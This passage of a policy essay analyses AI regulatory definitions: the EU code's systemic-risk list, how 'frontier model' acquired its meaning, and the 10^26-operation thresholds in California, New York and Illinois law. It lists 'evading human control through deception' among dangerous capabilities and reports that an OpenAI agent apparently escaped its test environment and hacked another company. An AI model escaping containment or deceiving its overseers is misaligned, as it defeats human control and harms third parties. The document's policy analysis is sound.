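|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | The four, plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination | On the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | The four, plus large-scale illegal discrimination | On the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | The four | On an optional list |
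| Final, July 2025 | The four | An example to consider when looking for further risks |

The first draft's list comes from DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept automated AI research but moved it into the category about losing human oversight. It also had a second list of risks that signatories would have to consider, including privacy, child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent. This second list included the danger that many services would fail together because they relied on the same few models, which is close to the financial meaning of systemic risk. The final list of risks doesn't mention this danger.

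### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft caused the most anger. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology (CDT) Europe told Euronews (2025) that considering the most serious risks to fundamental rights "would remain optional". In an open letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), campaign groups objected that protections against child sexual abuse material had become voluntary too. Politicians who had negotiated the Act also protested in a public letter, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. In their view, a model's capabilities were meant to determine whether it joined the tier, and its maker would then have to assess every kind of harm in the definition, much as very large platforms do.

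The drafters justified the change by arguing that the Act covers only risks that come from the special capabilities of the most advanced models. They also argued that other laws were better suited to the remaining risks. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, they added that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer can't know about, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for the risks from those uses.

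CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) answers the argument about other laws. The AI Act's main protections for fundamental rights apply to high-risk systems, and a product can use a very powerful model without being high-risk. Even the maker of a high-risk system must address only risks it can reduce through design or by providing information, which may exclude bias in someone else's model. The Digital Services Act covers a model developer only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine. The Digital Markets Act, which the drafters also mentioned, does not require companies to assess effects on fundamental rights.

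This reply is convincing, and it is stronger now than when it was made. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, so some of the protections the drafters were relying on don't apply yet.

The argument about capabilities is harder to settle. CDT cites research which found that larger language models can show more prejudice against African American English, even though they process it better, so at least some discrimination gets worse as models improve. This discrimination qualifies if "specific to" high-impact capabilities means only that greater capability makes a risk worse. If the phrase means that weaker models don't pose the risk at all, cyber offence and manipulation wouldn't qualify either, because people were using weaker models for both.

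The drafters' best defence is that only the most capable models can enable the very large attacks on their list, whereas the scale of discrimination depends mostly on how many employers or banks use a model and for what. That is a reasonable reading of the condition about capabilities. But the same definition explicitly mentions fundamental rights, and the negotiators who objected had themselves agreed to a text containing both. To read the condition this way, the drafters had to give fundamental rights less weight than those negotiators now wanted.

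The final version moved a little towards the critics' position. Signatories must list further risks that might be systemic, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power. They then check whether each risk has the essential characteristics of a systemic risk, one of which is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities.

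Suppose the company with the 150-billion-parameter model puts discrimination on its list. It might then drop it on the grounds that much smaller models also discriminate, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. It couldn't drop cyber offence this way, because the four specified risks don't have to pass that check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers must look for other risks as well, which is more accurate than the Center for Data Innovation's description of the code as narrowing systemic risk to those four. In practice the difference may be small, since the company decides which other risks to keep and has an incentive to keep few.

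### Wider accounts of systemic risk

Researchers have used the term for a much larger set of harms. Carey cites a taxonomy by Risto Uuk and colleagues (2024) that draws on a review of earlier research and has thirteen categories of systemic risk and fifty contributing factors. The categories include environmental harm, structural discrimination and failures of governance as well as loss of control. Such a review shows what researchers have worried about, but not how likely each harm is or whether a model's developer could do anything about it. It is therefore better evidence that the code's list is incomplete than that the code should require companies to assess all thirteen categories.

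The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 uses the term differently, even though Yoshua Bengio led that report and also chaired one of the groups that wrote the code. The report classifies biological attacks, cyberattacks and manipulation as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction. It reserves "systemic risks" for a separate group, including privacy, environmental damage, disruption of the labour market, and market concentration, which creates single points of failure. None of the code's four systemic risks is in that group. The code had to follow the Act's definition and the report didn't, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean Bengio changed his mind. An official who read both could easily misunderstand what the term meant in either one.

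In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh explains how smaller harms could together matter as much as a single disaster. In the familiar "decisive" account, the catastrophe comes from one event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing power. In the "accumulative" account, many smaller disruptions build up and interact. Manipulation erodes trust, economic shocks weaken governments, and insecure software leaves essential services exposed, until society can no longer recover from a crisis it would once have survived.

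If this is right, assessing risks one at a time is dangerous. A company could correctly judge each risk from its model to be acceptable, and every other company could do the same, while the total risk kept rising. The code partly accounts for this, because signatories are to consider whether a risk could trigger others. But this is only a "contributing" characteristic, so a risk that triggers others still doesn't count as systemic unless it is also specific to high-impact capabilities.

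The difficulty with the accumulative account is that nobody has a reliable way to measure how close a society is to the point where it can't recover. Palumbo notes that there is no unified theory of systemic risk for society as a whole. A regulator can't reasonably fine a company for its contribution to a total that nobody can calculate, but it could track some of the connections through which harms add up.

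### What a concept based on connections would add

Suppose ten hospitals use AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and each model has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If each hospital uses a different model and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^−20. If they all use the same model, the chance is 1%.

The expected number of hospital failures is 0.1 a year in both cases, and a developer that tested its own model would find the same 1%. But when one hospital's system fails, the other nine can take its patients, which is impossible when all ten fail together. Assessing each model by itself would miss this difference, just as the inspector who examined Bank C's own borrowers would have missed Bank A.

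Someone who thought of systemic risk in this way would consider measures much like those that regulators use for banks:

- a limit on how many essential services in a sector may rely on one model, similar to a limit on lending to one borrower
- a requirement that each service be able to switch to another model, or work without AI for a while
- a register of which essential services depend on which models
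- exercises in which a regulator simulates the sudden loss of a widely used model

The Act's duties on systemic risk include none of these. The code does list the number of users and interactions with other models among the possible sources of risk, so a developer may notice that many hospitals depend on its model. But the developer may not know which hospitals have a backup, and it can't make them arrange one. That would be a job for the hospitals and their regulators. Banks and insurers already have a similar duty under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. They have to consider whether they depend too heavily on a single technology supplier.

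A strict limit could do more harm than good. If one model has a 1% chance of failing at a hospital each year and the alternatives have a 3% chance, making nine of the ten hospitals use alternatives raises the expected number of failures from 0.1 to 0.28 a year. Different models may also fail on the same patients because they learned from much the same data, so using several may provide less protection than calculated. A backup requirement seems better than a limit because it lets every hospital use the best model while making a shared failure less damaging.

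The Act's concept is also better for some purposes. A model that helped someone start a pandemic would be a disaster however few hospitals used it, and the Act makes an identifiable company responsible for preventing that. Regulators using a concept based only on connections might overlook such a model before it caused harm. The EU needs both kinds of assessment, but it uses the name "systemic risk" for one that deals mainly with individual models. A health minister who hears that a developer has assessed its model's systemic risks could reasonably but wrongly assume that somebody has checked what would happen if every hospital lost access to the model on the same day.

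## "Frontier model": how a comparison became a regulatory category

The EU decides which models belong in its strictest tier partly by comparing them with the most advanced ones. In Britain and the United States, people usually call models at that level "frontier models". *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that "general-purpose" emphasizes the range of a model's abilities, "foundation" emphasizes its role as a base for other products, and "frontier" compares the model with other existing models. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing. This matters because governments have used the term to decide which models to test and which companies to ask for safety plans.

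### How the word acquired a sense of danger

The Oxford English Dictionary defines the adjective "frontier" as "at the forefront or cutting edge of research or technology", and its earliest example, from 1955, is about guided missiles. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) traces the phrase "frontier AI" to about 2018. Several of the earliest examples are Chinese. In March 2018, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, planned to train experts to work on frontier AI. A 2019 article by Chinese researchers proposed ethical guidelines for frontier AI in medicine, and another, on finance, counted expert systems as frontier AI, although they were already decades old. The phrase loosely meant "advanced AI" and had no particular connection with danger.

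That changed in the summer of 2023. On 6 July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as very capable foundation models whose abilities might be dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety". They gave four examples of such capabilities:

- letting a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader
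- hacking on a scale that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

They were writing for governments and wanted them to set safety standards, make developers register and report on their models, and enforce the rules, possibly by licensing. Seven of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and most of the others came from universities and think tanks. Jade Leung, one of those at OpenAI, later joined the leadership of the UK's AI Security Institute.

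Less than three weeks later, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum. They needed a definition for a different purpose, to decide who could join. Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large models that can perform many tasks and exceed the abilities of "the most advanced existing models". The definition doesn't mention danger and, read literally, excludes every model already in use, since no existing model can exceed the best existing one.

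Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Forum possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum says it does not lobby, although its members' fees fund it and one of its founding aims was to share knowledge with policymakers.

The British government adopted the word "frontier" that September, when it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce, announced in April, was now named for a kind of threat rather than a kind of technology. The government described "frontier AI" as models that could "severely threaten public safety and global security". Its explanation closely followed a July blog post by three people who had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*.

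Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained before that autumn's AI Safety Summit that ministers had let the industry set the agenda, and that OpenAI had coined the term. He was wrong about who coined it, but his larger complaint had some basis. An official announcement had used a definition from a paper with several industry authors less than three months after the paper appeared. The government then focused the summit's opening day on the risks of frontier AI.

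### One model, three definitions

In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, published in October 2023, Toner and Fist pointed out that people were using "frontier" for two different categories: models at or beyond the cutting edge, and models above some level of risk. They noted that a category based on risk doesn't fit the ordinary meaning of the word, because it would gradually fill up with models far behind the best. They preferred to define the term by comparison with the cutting edge. *Frontier AI Regulation* says some of its authors did too, because under a definition based on danger a regulator has to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it.

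The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The Forum made this definition wider than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule. It calls for independent auditors to inspect the leading AI companies, and it counts a model or system as frontier if its scores on a broad set of general benchmarks are "no more than a year behind" the best. The Forum's rule covers only models, but a model can also qualify through tests of high-risk capabilities. At least four people worked on both the auditing paper and *Frontier AI Regulation*, so some of the people who popularized the definition based on danger don't always use it.

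Suppose a company releases Model A, and testers find that it could guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon.

| Month | What happens | Is A the best model? | Could A be dangerous? | Is A within a year of the best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A comes out and beats every other model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | A rival releases Model B, which is better | No | Yes | Yes |
| 18 | B has been in wide use for a year | No | Yes | No |
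| 24 | A's developer lets anyone download it | No | Yes | No |

Under the twelve-month rule, A drops out a year after B overtakes it, not a year after its own release. By month 24, A has left both comparison-based categories, although it is probably more dangerous than ever because anyone can now run it privately and remove its safeguards. The 2023 post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* anticipated this problem, using the example that GPT-4 would stop being a frontier model once a much more powerful GPT-5 came out. It also warned that models behind the frontier would be available to more people and more kinds of people.

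Whether a model is dangerous can also change. If every company that sold synthetic DNA began screening its orders, A's instructions might no longer be enough to make a weapon. Anderljung and colleagues expected some models to leave their category as society's defences improved. That seems a much better reason for a model to leave than a competitor launching a new product.

The twelve-month rule also depends on how fast the field is moving. Suppose the best benchmark score a year ago was 100. If the best score today is 120, every model scoring between 100 and 120 is within a year of the best. If progress has slowed and the best score is 102, only models scoring between 100 and 102 are. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown could leave very few systems in the category. Rivals would have more time to catch up, which might offset this. Either way, the size of the category would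 depend on the pace of competition and not on how much harm the models could do.

The best definition depends on the government's purpose. If a government mainly wants information, it should look at the newest models, because people understand them least. Toner and Fist recommended starting with a register of such models for roughly this reason. But if it wants to keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, it should focus on any model with that ability, however old.

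A law that used "frontier" without defining it would probably get the comparison by default, since that is what the word ordinarily means.

### What governments looked at, and what they missed

By the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, the British government had moved from defining frontier AI by its danger to defining it by comparison with other models. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made there, cover highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Under the commitments, each company was to publish a safety framework explaining which severe risks the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. According to a Forum text reproduced on Longterm Wiki, 16 companies made the commitments and 12 major developers have published frameworks. Researchers have begun to grade these frameworks, as in *Evaluating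 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Governments also began testing models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before the models came out. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest* that voluntary commitments and "light-touch" institutes are far too small a response to the historic transformation that governments said they were facing. Both assessments could be right, since a test can be useful to developers even if they are free to ignore its results.

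The category directed attention away from narrow tools. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It identified over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be at least as deadly. The paper's definition excludes such a system because it isn't a foundation model. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws would suit narrow models better, since anyone who builds a model to make poisons intends the harm or can at least foresee it. But the tool in their example was built to discover medicines, so a law against building poison-making models would apply to the person who misused it and might not require anything of the company that made it.

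Older models that anyone can download are another gap, as Model A shows. Brundage and colleagues mostly exclude even new downloadable models because auditing them raises different problems.

The word also made it easier to overlook the companies that put models to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which argues that developers should have to explain why their systems are safe enough, explicitly leaves out firms that build products on someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues leave out firms that only deploy one. They justify this by pointing out that repairing the original model improves every product built on it, and they also want sector-specific checks. That is reasonable if somebody carries out those checks, because a hospital can still harm patients by relying on a well-audited model for a task the model does badly.

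A definition of frontier AI can include these things. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report from November 2026, covers agents and robots built on frontier models, as well as models at the forefront of specialized fields. An advanced biological design tool would therefore count. The definition also takes account of how people use a model, because its boundary moves with the tools and permissions they give a system. But a company would find it very hard to predict from this definition whether its next product was covered.

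### Should people stop using the word?

In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) objects that "frontier" suggests unclaimed territory, flatters developers, and draws attention to hypothetical harms.

The objection to the term's territorial meaning draws on American history. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) says that land grabs and gold rushes gave people "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". Settlers saw the land as empty, although people already lived there. Applied to AI, the image makes it easier to forget the writers and artists whose work developers used for training.

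"Frontier" is a flattering word. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* observes that it is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, citing Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act. It suggests that the word's association with discovery partly explains why the Forum chose it. This is an example of what Cappelen calls a lexical effect. A company will probably object if a regulator describes it as "high-risk", but it can use the description "frontier" in its advertisements.

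The objection about hypothetical harms was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no model then in use appeared to have the dangerous capabilities they described. By the summer of 2026, however, an OpenAI agent had reportedly escaped its testing environment and hacked another company, which involved two of the four capabilities on their list. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* argues more generally that researchers can study future systems without indulging in hype if they stay within what they can reasonably understand from present knowledge about AI and society. This defends the research, but it doesn't show that governments have divided their attention well. Toner and Fist, who support regulating frontier AI, say that discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly don't come from the most advanced systems, and that a government concerned only with the frontier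 would neglect them.

Defenders of the category also argue that it is useful because it is narrow. In 2023 the models that took the most computation cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so rules for them alone would automatically spare small developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that governing the frontier may be all that is achievable, because AI has too many uses for one set of rules and the ability to develop it spreads quickly to small groups that a state can't easily monitor.

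The argument about small developers is convincing. The argument about what is achievable also weakens the case for regulating only the frontier, because if abilities spread that quickly, a dangerous ability will soon appear in models no longer at the frontier. Rules for the frontier would mainly delay the danger. That delay could be very valuable, but only if somebody used it to prepare defences.

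Another advantage of a narrow category is that people can drop it when it stops being useful. Anderljung and colleagues discuss regulating only models more capable than the best ones already shown to be safe, so that the category would shrink as regulators learned more. But they also warn of "regulatory creep", in which officials gradually extend the list of dangerous capabilities and burden developers too much. Brundage and colleagues say that any official threshold must be easy to change. A legislature needs time and enough votes to change a definition that researchers could revise in their next paper.

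Helfrich objects to both the word and the category, so replacing the word would address only some of the objections. If officials said "the most capable general-purpose models" instead, they would avoid the association with a gold rush and most of the flattery, but they would still be ignoring the drug-discovery tool and the hospital. *Safety cases for frontier AI* notes Helfrich's criticism in a footnote but keeps the term.

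### A different frontier for India

*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), a November white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, is written for a country that doesn't expect to build the largest models. It finds no agreed definition of frontier AI and lists five approaches: relative capability, capability and risk, training compute, a mixture of capability and size, and the view that the term is simply hype. Ravindran and colleagues favor what they call "right-sized" AI, meaning that a public body should first decide what a task requires and whether it needs AI at all, and then choose the smallest model that will do the job with a margin of safety.

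They also borrow a meaning of "frontier" from economics. A Pareto frontier is the set of options that nobody can improve on in one respect without losing something in another. Suppose Model X scores 90 on a test and uses 100 units of computing, Model Y scores 85 and uses 5, and Model Z scores 80 and uses 20. Z is not on this frontier, because Y scores higher and uses less computing. X and Y are both on it, because X scores highest and Y uses the least computing. A ranking by performance alone would put only X at the frontier, and a state government choosing software for thousands of rural clinics might never consider Y.

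Ravindran and colleagues use OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, to illustrate the resources used when performance is the only goal. The main effort used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, or 880,000 agent-hours. About 100 agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, in roughly 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. Ravindran and colleagues take this as evidence for dividing hard problems into smaller ones. The evidence is weak because the smaller group solved a different problem, and nobody knows whether it could have solved the main one.

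Their policy argument is better. India has computing power and skilled people, but they are unevenly distributed, and public services have to work in many languages on limited budgets. Imported frontier models would leave the government with little control over how the models behave or where sensitive data goes. Ravindran and colleagues would have India adopt defences that others have already tested against threats every country faces, and save its own effort for risks specific to India. A country that followed this advice would rely heavily on small, specialized and older models, which definitions of "frontier" tend to leave out. It would benefit from other governments' testing of frontier models, but it would need its own ways to check most of the AI it used.

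### The White House's voluntary reviews

The American government now also has to apply some version of the category. Under the executive order Donald Trump signed in June 2026, it seeks a month's access to advanced models before their release. A definition based on danger is awkward here, because officials want access partly to find out whether the models are dangerous. Comparing a new model with existing ones is easier, since the developer can run standard benchmarks itself. But the comparison would miss a cheap model that was two years behind the best models overall but unusually good at designing viruses.

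Because the reviews are voluntary, they can't settle what counts as a frontier model. A company that thinks its model falls outside the category can decline to hand it over, and no court will have to decide whether the company was right. State legislators were writing duties that courts could enforce, so they needed a firmer boundary and chose a threshold based on the number of computing operations used in training.

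## The compute threshold: how American laws define a frontier model

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The number comes from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which used it only as a placeholder.

### A temporary number

Biden's order made companies report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", and it defined them in two ways, both of which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes. The broad definition had four main conditions:

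- The model had learned from broad data, generally without people labelling it.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It was applicable in a wide range of contexts.
- It did very well, or would after easy modifications, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

Such tasks included helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, hacking automatically on a large scale, and evading human control through deception. These examples closely match three of the four dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues had listed that July. A model stayed in the category even if its developer had added safeguards meant to keep users from reaching its dangerous abilities.

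This describes the government's worry fairly well, but a company planning a model couldn't have known whether the model would fit the description. The order therefore told the Department of Commerce to write a technical definition and keep it up to date. Until the department did so, companies would have to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a virus.

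The most capable models of the time were trained with at most 5 × 10^25 operations, so the general threshold was at least twice as high as the figure for any model in use. It applied to the next generation of models, whose abilities nobody had seen yet. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had adopted the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws by a Washington think tank, finds that most state bills still use it as their reference point.

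The threshold is the total number of operations over the whole of training. CSIS and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) both mistakenly describe it as a number of operations per second. A data centre that performs 10^20 operations a second would reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

### How "or" became "and"

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, used the number in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. In the version that the state Senate passed that May, a "covered model" was one that met either of two tests:

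- Its training took more than 10^26 operations.
- Its training took enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, judged by common benchmarks.

The second test was there to keep the law from going out of date as developers learned to do more with less computation.

Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the expected-performance test and added a cost test. The bill now covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. For a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

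The two versions therefore had different logic:

- May 2024: compute above 10^26 **or** expected performance at the level of a 10^26 model from 2024
- Final: compute above 10^26 **and** cost above $100 million

A second test joined by "or" can only add models to a category, while one joined by "and" can only remove them. Three hypothetical models show which kinds of models the amendment affected.

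| Model | Training compute | Training cost | As good as a 10^26 model from 2024? | May version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | $250 million | Yes | Covered | Covered |
| B, with a better algorithm | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |
| C, with cheaper chips | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | Yes | Covered | Not covered |

The cost test would have changed nothing at first, because in 2024 any training run above 10^26 cost more than $100 million anyway. It would have started to matter as computing got cheaper. In effect, the line was

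max(10^26, $100 million ÷ price of one operation)

If a dollar buys 10^18 operations, $100 million buys 10^26, and the cost and compute thresholds are equal. If a dollar buys 3 × 10^18, the effective compute threshold rises to 3 × 10^26. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the bill itself set the cost threshold at $100 million, rising each year with inflation, so only another Act could have lowered it.

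The amendment made it much easier for a dangerous model to fall outside the law, but the May version also had problems. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26, and it came out in February 2025. A court would therefore have had no benchmark scores from a known 10^26 model from 2024 to use for comparison. The standard would also have stayed at the 2024 level as the field advanced, so it would eventually have covered ordinary models.

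Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. As CSIS quotes him, he objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The objection was stronger against the final text than against the May version, which would have covered at least some smaller models.

### The definition that spread

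After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put their recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It has three connected definitions, which the California Department of Technology sets out:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.
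- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.
- A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law has no cost test for the model, so Model C would be covered after all, though Model B would not. Money affects only how much the company has to do. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, while smaller ones must publish a much shorter report about each frontier model. Both must report certain incidents. Summaries of the law often leave out the smaller developers. CSIS's summary does, as does the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), although the committee had described both tiers correctly a year earlier.

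SB 53 also covers fewer kinds of model than SB 1047. SB 1047 covered any AI model above its thresholds, but SB 53 covers only foundation models, which must learn from a broad data set, be "designed for generality of output", and be adaptable to many tasks. The European Parliament proposed almost the same conditions in 2023, but the EU later replaced them with a test of what a model can do. A model trained only on genomes would probably fail SB 53's conditions however much computation it used, whereas Biden's order would have covered it from 10^23 operations.

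California's legislators recognized in the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that the law leaves gaps, since models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and need further legislation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally looked more like the final SB 1047. It required both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, if they cost at least $5 million. CSIS suggests that legislators were thinking of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model said to have cost only about $6 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost test and the distillation clause with California's wording.

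CSIS thinks New York's legislators probably dropped the distillation clause because developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models. That is a good reason to widen the clause, but it doesn't explain deleting it. It seems likelier that they wanted to match California.

Illinois used California's definition in its SB 315, and so did the drafters of a pending Massachusetts bill.

| Definition | Kind of model | Compute | Money | Other ways in |
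|---|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14110, broad | Broad data, many uses, tens of billions of parameters | No line | No test | None; it must also be good at dangerous tasks |
| EO 14110, placeholder | Any | Above 10^26 | No test | Above 10^23 for mainly biological data |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Any | Above 10^26 | No test | Expected to match a 10^26 model from 2024 |
| SB 1047, final | Any | Above 10^26 | And cost above $100 million | Fine-tuned from a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million |
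| SB 53 | Foundation model | Above 10^26, including later training | Revenue above $500 million brings stricter duties | None |
| RAISE, before March 2026 | Any | Above 10^26 | And cost above $100 million | Distilled models costing at least $5 million |
| RAISE, amended, and Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | None |

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Compute is known in advance, and it is also a single number that an inspector with access to a company's records can check. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares it with two similar measures, the number of parameters and the size of the training data, and notes that experts often consider compute the best of the three because it tracks performance most closely and is hard to manipulate. For example, a company could reduce its parameter count by training a smaller model for longer, but the longer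 training would still count toward compute.

The main weakness is that the threshold uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. The first proxy fails for Model B, which is as capable as Model A with less than a sixth of the computation. The second fails for a model that writes excellent poetry but knows no chemistry. A rule that relies on both can gradually stop serving its purpose even if its wording stays the same.

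How easy compute is to check depends on who is checking. AI companies usually keep their figures secret, so researchers, journalists and rival companies have to estimate them. In 2026 their estimates for one leading company turned out to be too high.

### How many models cross the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast how many publicly released models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. At the time, about 30 models had passed 10^25 and two had passed 10^26.

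| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10^26, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest training run, new models per year | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |

They started from the total computation available for AI. They had estimates of its annual growth from two sources, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and gave the first three times as much weight, which comes to about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided this amount among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training computation went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

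The forecast draws on a list of notable models from the research group Epoch AI, so it probably undercounts less prominent models. Kumar and Manning also warn that the figures aren't a count of the models covered by any particular law. The forecast would include a Chinese model that nobody offers in Europe or America, even though it wouldn't be subject to the rules of either place.

Later figures from Epoch AI are hard to reconcile with the forecast. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch was tracking three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That makes about 18 models above 10^25, fewer than the 30 or so of a year before. A model's training compute doesn't fall after training ends, so the two counts must rest on different lists or estimates. To reach even the low end of the forecast, developers would have to release more than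 one model above 10^26 a month until the end of 2028.

Epoch AI projected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation cites this projection and complains that lawmakers had meant to cover only a handful. Either the projections are too high, or companies have trained large models whose compute outsiders haven't been able to estimate. It is hard to tell which without disclosure from the companies.

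### Capable models below the line

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with far fewer. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

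This is the best evidence so far that the American definition misses models it was meant for. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that McCandlish's figures include the later stages of training. California counts those stages too, so the models are probably below the legal threshold.

SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic despite the disclosure. As another user pointed out in reply to backslashN, "most" means that the largest Claude models could have used more compute than the threshold. A company needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer. But it has to publish reports only on new models that are themselves frontier models, so it might have to report on a large model and not on a smaller, newer one that was more capable.

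As algorithms improve, anyone updating the threshold may have to choose between covering the same abilities and covering the same number of models. If efficiency doubled every year, a training run of 1.25 × 10^25 operations in 2026 would achieve what took 10^26 in 2023, so a legislature would have had to cut the threshold to an eighth over those three years to cover the same abilities. But if companies were also training bigger models, it would have had to raise the threshold to cover the same number of them. The Center for Data Innovation complains both that a growing number of models exceed the threshold and that capable models fall below it, but no single change to the threshold could fix both problems.

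Distillation makes the gap wider. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then has it teach a model with 30 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens of its output. Training the small model takes

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 operations,

less than a fiftieth of California's threshold. The small model may still have much of the large one's ability. The EU's count includes the computation that went into generating synthetic training data, but California's definition mentions only the training run and later modifications, so the teacher's compute may not count at all.

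A third gap comes from computation after training. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, and they often do better when they have more time. A model with 200 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^11. A thousand-token answer takes about 4 × 10^14 operations, and a million tokens of reasoning take about 4 × 10^17. The longer run may solve problems that the shorter one can't, but neither adds to the training total, so an operator can make a model more capable without bringing it closer to the threshold.

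### Who may change the number

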